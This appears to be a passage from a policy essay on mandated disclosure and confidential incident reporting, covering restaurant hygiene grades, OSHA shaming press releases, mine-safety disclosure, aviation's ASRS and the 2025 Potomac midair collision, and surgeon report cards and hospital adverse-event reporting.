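Measured in logarithms, food-borne admissions in Southern California fell by 0.19 (about 17 per cent) both in Los Angeles and in the neighbouring counties, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the neighbouring counties. The effect of grading is therefore close to zero. The original equation, however, replaces both of the neighbours' trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. Los Angeles then seems to have had an extra fall of about 0.15 in food-borne admissions and an extra rise of about 0.14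 in other digestive admissions, which together make an apparent fall of nearly 0.3 in food-borne admissions relative to the others.

Correcting the equation alone shrinks the estimated effect of compulsory display from 0.31 to 0.20 when the rest of California is the comparison, as in the original study. The effect becomes statistically insignificant only when the researchers also count campylobacter, a common food-borne infection that Jin and Leslie left out. The outbreak is therefore a more serious problem for the original result than the error in the equation.

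Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintained that hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that admissions had not fallen significantly relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which would make them a poor comparison group. Restaurant chains, for example, might have raised their standards across the region.

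Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) give good reasons to doubt this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. The decline began in 1994, more than three years before the first grade card. Any spillover should also have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, but the original method gives an equally large effect throughout Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's count, restaurants in Los Angeles spent roughly 85 per cent of that quarter without a card, because most were still waiting for their first inspection under the new system. The few cards on display are unlikely to have protected diners in San Diego, 120 miles away.

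Handan-Nader and Ho quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that the corrected equation is more trustworthy, and that media attention, political pressure and new educational efforts could also have affected the Los Angeles results. The King County trial found no evidence of a health benefit, though it had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall in reported illness if there was one. Grading may still prevent some illness, since a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect. But the 20 per cent figure from Los Angeles is no longer good evidence for disclosure, and the city's grades, which both supporters and critics of disclosure had praised, are now a weaker example.

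### Generous inspectors and missing grades

Nobody in this exchange disputed that scores rose or that customers favoured A restaurants, and Ho and colleagues did not re-examine either finding. But the hospital data had been the main evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, inspectors' leniency could explain much more of the rise in scores.

The scores are clear evidence that inspectors were sometimes lenient. Jin and Leslie found that scores were spread smoothly before the grade cards were introduced. Afterwards there was a sharp spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie think it much more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation to help restaurants that had just missed the grade than that restaurants stopped cleaning once they were good enough for an A. An inspector could turn an 87 into a 90 by ignoring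 signs of cockroaches, and an A brought an average restaurant nearly $13,000 a year more in revenue than a B.

The spike doesn't show how many of the new A grades were undeserved, or that inspectors inflated scores well above 90, where they had no obvious reason to. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58 per cent of the county's restaurants had an A when the programme began and 83 per cent did by 2003. Either cleaner kitchens or more lenient grading could have produced that rise. The two would affect diners very differently, since diners might choose restaurants less carefully if nearly all of them displayed an A.

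Inspectors can also disagree with one another. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* examined the grades New York City introduced in July 2010. According to a summary by Ho and colleagues, it concluded that scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable, and that the system distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. When a grade depends heavily on the inspector, a restaurant has less to gain from cleaning and customers learn less from the grade.

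From October 2011, Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to receive a letter grade. Inspectors arrived unannounced and asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted its grade posted on the county website. The manager had to answer before the inspection began, so the restaurant couldn't withhold a bad grade after seeing it. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, found that only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade.

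Of the restaurants that declined to post a grade, 49 per cent would have earned an A, so poor hygiene does not fully explain why restaurants declined. Among A restaurants, those with more violations were more likely to post their grade than the cleanest ones.

This contradicts a standard economic argument that voluntary disclosure should be enough. Suppose customers assume the worst about any restaurant that doesn't show a grade. The cleanest of these restaurants then gains by revealing its grade, which lowers the average of those left, so the next cleanest reveals its grade too, and so on until only the dirtiest have a reason to withhold theirs. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to set themselves apart from average ones eager to display an A. These restaurants had better customer reviews and inspection histories, so they needed a grade less.

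Where display is voluntary, as in Maricopa, customers can't safely read a missing grade as a bad one, and the dirtiest restaurants benefit from that confusion, which compulsory display removes. Voluntary cards seemed to work almost as well as compulsory ones in Los Angeles, where Jin and Leslie estimated that voluntary cards raised scores by 3.25 points, but restaurants there may have been preparing for their own city to make display compulsory.

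### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) publicises bad inspection results but does not grade every workplace. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. Each release named the employer, described the violations and stated the fine. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press.

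*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses the cut-off to measure the effect of this publicity. An employer fined $41,000 probably runs much the same kind of workplace as one fined $39,000, but OSHA is far more likely to issue a press release about the first. If neighbouring workplaces behave differently after fines just above the cut-off than after fines just below it, the publicity is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if employers could bargain their fines down to just below the cut-off, but OSHA never announced the cut-off to the public.

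Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same sector because they were the most likely to see the news and worry about getting the same treatment. In the 2017 version of *Regulation by Shaming*, he found that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at later inspections of those within 5 kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. Earlier research had found that inspecting a workplace reduced violations at its later inspections by only 28 to 48 per cent.

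In that version, OSHA would need at least 40 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. Johnson's published paper raised the number to 210, probably because it covers a wider area. Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming* show improvements up to 50 kilometres away and put the average improvement across that area at 75 per cent of what OSHA would achieve by inspecting every peer workplace. One release can reach many more workplaces than one inspector can, so even a weaker effect at each adds up to a large total.

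This is valuable to an agency with few inspectors. OSHA and its state counterparts did 75,000 inspections in 2016, while 8 million workplaces had to comply with the rules. At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected less than once a century.

OSHA's inspectors count the violations, so a drop could reflect a change in what they record. Johnson therefore also counted inspections that OSHA opened after a death, the hospitalisation of at least three workers or another very serious accident, and these dropped too. Such accidents are much harder to hide or reclassify than a missing guardrail, so employers probably did make their workplaces safer. This is stronger evidence than what is left from the Los Angeles hospital data.

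The releases could have changed employers' behaviour by making them worry about OSHA inspections or about how their own workers would react. A manager who reads about a $73,275 fine at a local poultry plant, one of Johnson's examples, may conclude that inspectors are more active than he had thought. Or he may expect his employees to read the story and demand safer conditions, ask for higher pay or leave. Johnson found large improvements where unions were strong and none where they were weak, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. If employers had feared only OSHA, there should have been some improvement where unions were weak too.

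The union pattern is not conclusive, because well-organised workers may also be better at bringing in inspectors, but it suggests that the same press release could achieve little where workers have no way to use it. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers, according to Johnson's slides. The American Economic Association warns in its summary of the study that the decline of unions and local news could weaken the policy, although workers can now also publicise bad conditions on social media.

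### Mine-safety records in financial reports

US mine owners provide a test of giving more publicity to safety records that were already public. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law mainly about financial regulation, required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to repeat the government's mine-safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists health and safety violations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths among the required contents. Companies must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious orders, such as one declaring an imminent danger.

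Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners did not have to file these reports. In this difference-in-differences comparison, safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the mines covered by the rule. Labour productivity also fell. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that the study covered 151 registered mine owners and measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain the fall in citations.

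The loss of productivity makes the safety result more believable. Slower, more careful work would lower output per worker, but if mines had only reported fewer injuries or argued inspectors out of citations, there would have been no reason for it to fall. The fall also means that the improvement had a cost for the companies, whereas British companies cut emissions under carbon reporting without a significant change in their margins.

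But registered companies tend to be larger and more visible than private mine owners, so other pressures on large mining companies at the time could have contributed to the difference.

Mining companies had their own complaint about the rule. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, they must disclose citations even if the mine-safety agency later reduces or withdraws them, which happens to a substantial share. A mine owner can therefore get bad publicity for a violation that was later withdrawn. This gives the owner a reason to avoid citations, but also to dispute doubtful ones with inspectors.

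### Available facts and noticed facts

A fact can be public for years without affecting anyone's decisions, because looking it up takes time and the reward is too small for most people. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the mine study, found that a company lost on average 0.39 per cent of its value when it disclosed an imminent-danger order. Someone with $10,000 invested would lose $39. Few small investors would regularly search government records for every mine a company owns to avoid that loss, but they might notice a warning in company filings they already follow.

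Large investors have far more at stake and can pay analysts to search for safety records, but Christensen and colleagues concluded in another early version of their paper that putting these records in financial reports appeared to make investors more aware of them. The fall in share prices isn't enough to show this, because investors would probably react to an imminent-danger order however they learned of it.

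Publicity also changes what managers expect. The head of a mining company may reasonably hope that nobody will check a government database, but has to assume that shareholders, journalists and the company's own directors will see its financial reports. An employer who sees a competitor's fine in the local newspaper knows that his workers may have read about it too, so he has a reason to act before anyone complains.

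Even a little extra effort can discourage people from using published information. In Maricopa, the full inspection results and the grading rules were online throughout, so a customer could work out a missing grade with one extra click and a short calculation. Restaurants that declined a grade were evidently not worried that many customers would do this.

Attention is limited, so this approach becomes less effective as more agencies use it. An annual report that repeated every public fact about a company would bury its safety record again. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn about this kind of crowding-out. OSHA avoided it by publicising only its larger fines. A local newspaper editor might run a story about a $40,000 penalty, but would soon stop reading the agency's press releases if it sent one for every fine.

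## Confidential incident reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Washington's Dulles Airport in cloud and turbulence when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to pass the warning to other airlines, according to a NASA presentation (2021).

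According to an earlier NASA presentation (2017), the warning also reached the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. The reporting system set up after the crash gave airlines a way to learn from each other's near misses but did not make the FAA act on them. In January 2025, another 67 people died near a different Washington airport after years of warnings.

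Aviation's reporting system removes names because it depends on people describing mistakes that nobody else may have noticed. Often only the crew knows that it misread a clearance. Restaurant grades and OSHA press releases, by contrast, work by attaching a name to a bad result, and a restaurant inspector can find cockroaches in a kitchen without the owner's help.

### From a pilot's report to a public database

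The FAA began collecting such reports in 1975, but pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA took over the programme, which the FAA still funds, and it became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA doesn't license or penalise pilots, and it already had researchers studying how crews make mistakes.

According to the FAA, pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can file a report when they are involved in or see something they believe compromised safety. They can also report a hazard that hasn't yet led to an incident, such as a confusing chart.

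Specialists screen each report and alert the organisations concerned if they find a critical hazard. Analysts then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add standard codes so that others can search for similar events. The results go into a public database that covers 1988 onwards. NASA also publishes a newsletter, holds monthly calls with the industry and carries out studies on request, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the 2025 crash.

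De-identification covers companies as well as people. Many reports also give the location as "Airport ZZZ", but analysts can leave the real location in. In April 2024, for example, a pilot landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington reported that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his plane and that controllers had given no warning. The published version names the airport, the approach and the runway, so anyone could have used it to look for a pattern.

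The safe harbour has two parts. FAA rules forbid the agency to use an ASRS report as evidence against the person who filed it. And if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend his licence as long as the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have filed within ten days, and the FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years.

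A pilot who drifts above his assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to file a report that evening, in case a controller noticed, while a pilot who flew drunk gains nothing by filing.

### Keeping the investigator away from the regulator

ASRS is voluntary, but airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. It also hears appeals from pilots whom the FAA has penalised. The NTSB is independent of the FAA, which writes the rules and would have a reason not to blame them if it led the investigations itself. The NTSB put much of the blame for the 2025 crash on the FAA.

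Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes. A pilot's report goes to a committee with members from management, the union and the FAA, which decides whether to accept it. The report has to be timely and detailed, and the committee won't accept one that appears to involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. Nobody can use an accepted report to discipline the pilot. Unlike at ASRS, the regulator helps review the reports, so pilots have to trust the agreement that protects them. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme.

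These programmes still depend on somebody noticing an event and deciding to report it. Airlines therefore also download data from their planes' flight recorders, which capture events that the crew missed or chose not to report.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme pools hundreds of thousands of reports, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and FAA radar data from more than 120 million. Membership grew from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. A contractor removes identifying details, and members see only combined results. An airline can learn that its planes trigger more collision alerts than average, but not which of its rivals is doing worst. Airlines can therefore contribute their own bad results without competitors using them in advertising.

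Hospitals have tried to copy this model, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looks to it for lessons on monitoring AI systems.

### Evidence that reporting works

According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, an older paper, ASRS reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, most of them from pilots. NASA wrote in its newsletter that it had processed about half a million by 2001. This suggests that pilots trust the system, or at least value the immunity, but it doesn't show that flying became safer.

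A presentation by NASA (2021) says the reports have supported research on fatigue, cockpit automation and crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work. But an evaluation by the FAA and NASA found that the system for sending the industry urgent warnings about hazards needed improvement. The older paper names immunity and confidentiality as the main constraints on progress. For instance, once analysts have removed a reporter's name, nobody can call the reporter to clarify the report.

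In at least one clear case, information changed what an operator did. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. The operator had apparently not known about the problem, so it didn't need a fine or bad publicity to make it act.

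The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, uses safety data to choose priorities. The FAA says the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team's work, which involved far more than reading incident reports. A difference-in-differences study isn't possible because no comparable group of American airlines was unaffected by these changes.

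The effect of ASRS has been hard to separate from that of other safety measures since it began. The Flight 514 crash also prompted the FAA to require airliners to carry equipment that sounds an alarm when they get too close to the ground. This common safety rule and ASRS were introduced within about two years of each other, so if fewer planes hit mountains afterward, the alarm is at least as good an explanation as the reporting system.

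Researchers also cannot calculate an incident rate from the reports, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. That share varies with the reporter's motives. Pilots who broke a rule in view of radar have a clear reason to file, because filing gives them immunity. Pilots who had a scare but broke no rule gain nothing from filing, except that it might make a later approach safer.

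Reagan National shows how large the gaps in reporting can be. Between 1988 and 2024 the public ASRS database gained only 33 reports of close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport, fewer than one a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 a year through their companies' programmes. The Army's near-miss system had none from October 2019 to February 2025, although military helicopters made 79 per cent of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in 2024. The lack of Army reports did not mean that its pilots had no problem there.

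### The collision near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on a published path called Route 4. An American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, was landing on runway 33, which meant crossing the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, half a mile from the airport, and everyone on board both aircraft died.

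The route was dangerous even when pilots followed it correctly. A helicopter flying over the eastern bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on a normal descent to runway 33. The gap was smaller farther out over the river. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see the planes and stay clear of them, which is difficult at night against city lights. The Black Hawk's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but investigators concluded that the crew didn't know a collision was coming.

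Soon after the crash, ASIAS gave the NTSB a count of earlier close encounters between commercial planes and helicopters. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the two had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. Most of these encounters were probably routine, because a helicopter crew that could see the plane was allowed to pass that close. But in 85 of them, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

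The information was spread across several systems:

| Record | Who could see it | Close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS public database | Anyone | 33 reports, 1988–2024 |
| Airline pilots' protected reports | Each pilot's airline, ASIAS | 85 reports, February 2020–October 2024 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA, ASIAS | 26 reports, January 2011–August 2023 |
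| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA, ASIAS | 90 reports, March 2013–March 2024 |
| Radar data | FAA, ASIAS | 15,214 encounters, October 2021–December 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None, October 2019–February 2025 |

(The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters match by coincidence. They cover different periods, and the pilots did not necessarily report those encounters.)

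A separate public database of near midair collisions might have helped, but the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 because of a software change.

### Why nobody acted on the data

One reason is that the measure people usually watched made the airport look better than average. Airliners carry a system that orders pilots to climb or descend when a collision seems likely. Planes near Reagan National received 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But to avoid false alarms near the ground, the system doesn't issue these orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, so it issued none where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. ASIAS analysts noticed some risk near two bridges farther from the runway, where planes were higher. Below 900 feet the system still gives a weaker warning that traffic is nearby, but about half of the airliners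 using the airport weren't set up to record it.

Radar didn't have this gap, but nobody used it to look for the problem. ASIAS had the radar data but didn't actively monitor them. The FAA used one radar system mainly to study efficiency. Another was designed to identify risky encounters, and it flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions because, Homendy explains, they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. A helicopter could pass very close to an airliner without breaking any rules.

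Pilots were also breaking some rules. FAA data for the 13 months to January 2025 show that 49 per cent of flights on the part of Route 4 that includes the crash site exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The Army didn't know this because it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. Defence Department policy required one, but an Army official said the department had refused to pay for it.

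PSA Airlines had the opposite difficulty. It had a working safety programme and reviewed its pilots' reports, but it couldn't see the FAA's radar data, and the pooled results it received were three to six months old. The helicopter operators were mostly unaware that they had been setting off alarms in airliners. A helicopter without the same equipment gets no signal when an airliner's alarm sounds, and the FAA had no regular process for telling the helicopter's operator.

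Controllers in the airport's own tower had already identified the hazard, so better-connected data was not all that was needed. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't adopt it. The group also asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying its charts use "hotspots" for aircraft on the ground.

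The FAA was also supposed to review the helicopter routes every year, but could not produce records of those reviews. On March 14, 2025, six weeks after the crash and three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the section of Route 4 that the controllers had wanted changed.

The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review the routes and available data, and its failure to act on recommendations among the probable causes. It also listed heavy reliance on pilots to see other aircraft and errors by the helicopter crew and the tower. It listed the lack of data sharing between organisations only as a contributing factor. Better sharing might have brought in someone with more influence than the tower controllers, but the FAA could close the route and already had enough information to do so.

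### What the investigators recommended

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In its letters to the agencies, the NTSB (2026) asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of all such encounters and their locations, and notify everyone involved in a near miss while the data still exist. It asks the Army to start monitoring helicopter flight data and find out why its pilots don't file reports.

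A public database would let a local newspaper or a member of Congress ask why one airport had so many close encounters. That would add outside pressure, which the confidential system was not designed to create. A standard definition of a near miss would also give reviewers less discretion over what counts as one.

Other NTSB recommendations would set common baselines. The board wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's position signals and warns the crew aloud. In a simulation of the crash, this equipment first warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. The board had recommended wider use of this technology before, and it names the FAA's failure to adopt it as another contributing factor. In November 2024, the FAA responded to a recommendation about air-tour flights by saying that existing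 requirements were adequate and that it would not pursue more. The NTSB could publish its disagreement but could not overrule the FAA.

### Immunity and accountability

Immunity allows some people to escape punishment. A careless pilot can file a report mainly to keep his licence, and AOPA acknowledges in its article that some pilots file reports for protection. In 1979 the FAA proposed changing the terms of immunity, and the head of the pilots' association told Congress that removing it would make flying less safe.

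The pilots had the better argument. Suppose that pilots stray from their assigned altitude by mistake 1,000 times a year and that the FAA detects 50 cases. Without immunity, it can punish those 50 pilots but learns little about the other 950 errors. If immunity persuades pilots to report 400 errors, including the 50, the FAA gives up 50 punishments and learns about 350 errors it would have missed. The reports are useful whatever the pilots' reasons for filing them. Immunity may remove some extra care that the threat of punishment would have produced, but that effect is probably small for honest mistakes by people who would themselves die in a crash. The exclusions for crimes and deliberate violations keep the threat of punishment where it is more likely to deter, and the five-year condition stops a pilot from relying on immunity repeatedly.

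A promise of immunity does not guarantee reports, however. Army pilots told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, yet nobody in the brigade had filed any hazard report in the year before the crash. The pilots did not say why, but research on other pilots suggests that common reasons include the effort of filing, doubt that anything will change, and fear of the consequences.

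Formal immunity may also fail to protect a career. Controllers at Reagan National used their voluntary programme regularly, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final. After the crash, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers but not the more senior officials who had turned down the controllers' proposals. Homendy treats the managers' reassignment as a sign of a poor safety culture, though many people would call it accountability.

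The objection is stronger when secrecy protects organisations. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB, the independent accident investigator, may request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents, and it needs approval from the programme's executive board both to get the data and to publish them. It therefore can't search the pooled data for risks before an accident happens. There is some reason for these limits on reports and recorder data that airlines hand over voluntarily, because airlines might share less if outsiders could see the results. That reason doesn't apply to the FAA's radar data, which don't depend on voluntary reporting. The FAA could have used them to publish the number of close encounters at each airport without exposing any pilot who had filed a report.

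## Report cards and adverse-event reports in health care

Unlike a plane crash, a heart patient's death does not always mean that something went wrong, because patients can die even after excellent surgery. Anyone who judges a hospital by its results therefore has to allow for how ill its patients were. Hospital staff also find it harder than pilots to know what to report, because patients often get worse for reasons unrelated to their care.

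### Death rates for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Researchers call these published figures report cards.

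A raw death rate would penalise surgeons who take the hardest cases, so both states used risk adjustment. In the usual version, analysts use recorded facts such as age and other illnesses to estimate each patient's chance of dying, then add up the chances for a surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths. They divide the actual number by the expected number and multiply the result by the state's average death rate.

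Suppose a surgeon of average skill operates on 100 patients a year in a state where 3 per cent of bypass patients die. The formula gives 80 of her patients a 2 per cent chance of dying and the other 20 a 10 per cent chance, so it predicts 3.6 deaths. If that is right on average, her adjusted rate over many years will be 3 per cent. But she can see that five of the 20 are much frailer than their records suggest. Their real risk is 25 per cent, and that of the other 15 is 5 per cent. If she turns the five away, the formula predicts 3.1 deaths but she can expect 2.35. Her adjusted death rate falls to about 2.3 per cent even though her surgery has not improved.

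Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that surgeons may avoid sick patients even if the formula misses nothing. Skill probably matters most with the sickest patients, so a weak surgeon who operates only on healthier ones is harder to tell apart from a good one. A surgeon who fears a low ranking more than he values a high one will also avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. That fear is reasonable because the numbers are small. Before she turned anyone away, the average surgeon in the example would have had seven or more deaths in about one year in sixteen by chance alone.

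In a 1996 survey cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, 59 per cent said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

### Fewer deaths among the patients who had surgery

Early studies of New York's report cards found large improvements in bypass care (Hannan and colleagues, 1994; Peterson and colleagues, 1998). Peterson's team estimated that the cards had cut the 30-day death rate by 0.7 percentage points. Other researchers found that some poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients and that highly rated ones gained market share. These changes offered a plausible explanation for the improvement.

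However, these studies counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest, the death rate among those who remain falls even if nobody gets better care. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. A surgeon can decline to operate on such a patient but has almost no influence over whether the patient goes to hospital. Using insurance claims from 1987 to 1994, they compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states in a difference-in-differences analysis. They measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

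Between 1990 and 1994, that earlier spending fell by 7 per cent among bypass patients in the two report-card states and barely changed among those elsewhere. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by 8 or 9 per cent in both groups of states. Elderly people in New York and Pennsylvania had not become healthier than those in other states, so surgeons were probably choosing healthier patients.

The report cards also had some good effects. Severely ill heart-attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Healthier patients had more bypasses and slightly fewer return visits for heart failure.

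Sicker patients did worse. They had no more bypasses than before and fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery with a balloon. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points relative to healthier patients, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and their rate of repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 per cent. There was a significant rise in deaths among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Hospital spending rose by about 4 per cent. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

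When the researchers looked only at bypass patients, as earlier studies had, the report cards seemed to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. They attribute this apparent success to the shift towards operating on healthier patients.

The evidence that surgeons selected patients is stronger than the evidence that the report cards did net harm. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients, who made up only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so better surgery for the other three-quarters would hardly show up in their results. Only two states published these cards, and other changes in their heart care could have affected the results. When the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant. The data covered at most the first four years,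 and Dranove and colleagues accept that there could be large benefits later, once weak surgeons have improved or stopped operating.

A state could keep its report card and remove some of the incentive to select patients by changing which patients it counts. California and Wisconsin published deaths by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figure just by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that patient selection changed in those states, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. The design is promising, but the evidence for it is weak because California's programme took effect only in the last year of their data and both states used less detailed medical records.

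Keeping the results private would also reduce the temptation to select patients, but it might reduce the benefits too. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke and concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them.

### Harm that hospital staff don't report

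Hospitals also collect confidential incident reports from their own staff, in systems modelled on aviation's. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, requires the hospitals it pays to track medical errors, analyse their causes and take preventive action. In hospitals, unlike in aviation, researchers can estimate what share of incidents go unreported, because patients' medical records often contain evidence of the harm.

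The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) used these records to check hospitals' incident reporting systems. According to Roehr (2012), in *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events*, the office drew a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Reviewers looked for harm caused by medical care, and the office then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about those events. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimates that these systems captured only 14 per cent of the harm. The true share may be lower, since reviewers could not find harm that was missing from the records.

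Administrators said staff did not consider just over 60 per cent of all the events reportable. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time. This suggests that confusion about what to report was a bigger obstacle than fear. If so, a safe harbour like the one for pilots would not have helped much. But administrators may not know why staff did not report an event.

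The office repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals missed 49 per cent of the events and that for another 16 per cent it was unclear whether they had, which leaves 35 per cent that they definitely captured. They were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

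| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 | 94 |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the later study also counted harm that hospitals found through other surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40 per cent. Hospitals therefore seem to have improved mainly by looking for harm themselves, much as airlines use flight recorders to find events that pilots didn't report. But they investigated a smaller share of what they found. The share of patients who suffered harm fell only slightly, from 27 per cent in 2008 to 25 per cent in 2018.

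Hospitals also failed to report many events that they knew about and that federal programmes or state rules required them to report. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identifies 15 such events, of which hospitals had reported five. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had told the state. In another case, staff did not report an infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a legal duty to report achieves little if hospitals can decide for themselves which events it covers and nobody checks.

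The inspector general recommended that Medicare's hospital inspectors give more priority to the rule on tracking harm. Medicare had not implemented that recommendation when the office closed it in November 2025.

### Collecting reports without investigating them

Getting staff to file more reports might not help much. Macrae (2016) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that health care copied aviation's collection of reports but not the investigation and follow-up that make them useful. Airlines had investigated serious incidents for decades before they built large reporting systems. A report about a defective wire in one plane could therefore lead engineers to check every plane of that type. Hospitals had no comparable tradition, so they put their effort into forms, categories and databases.

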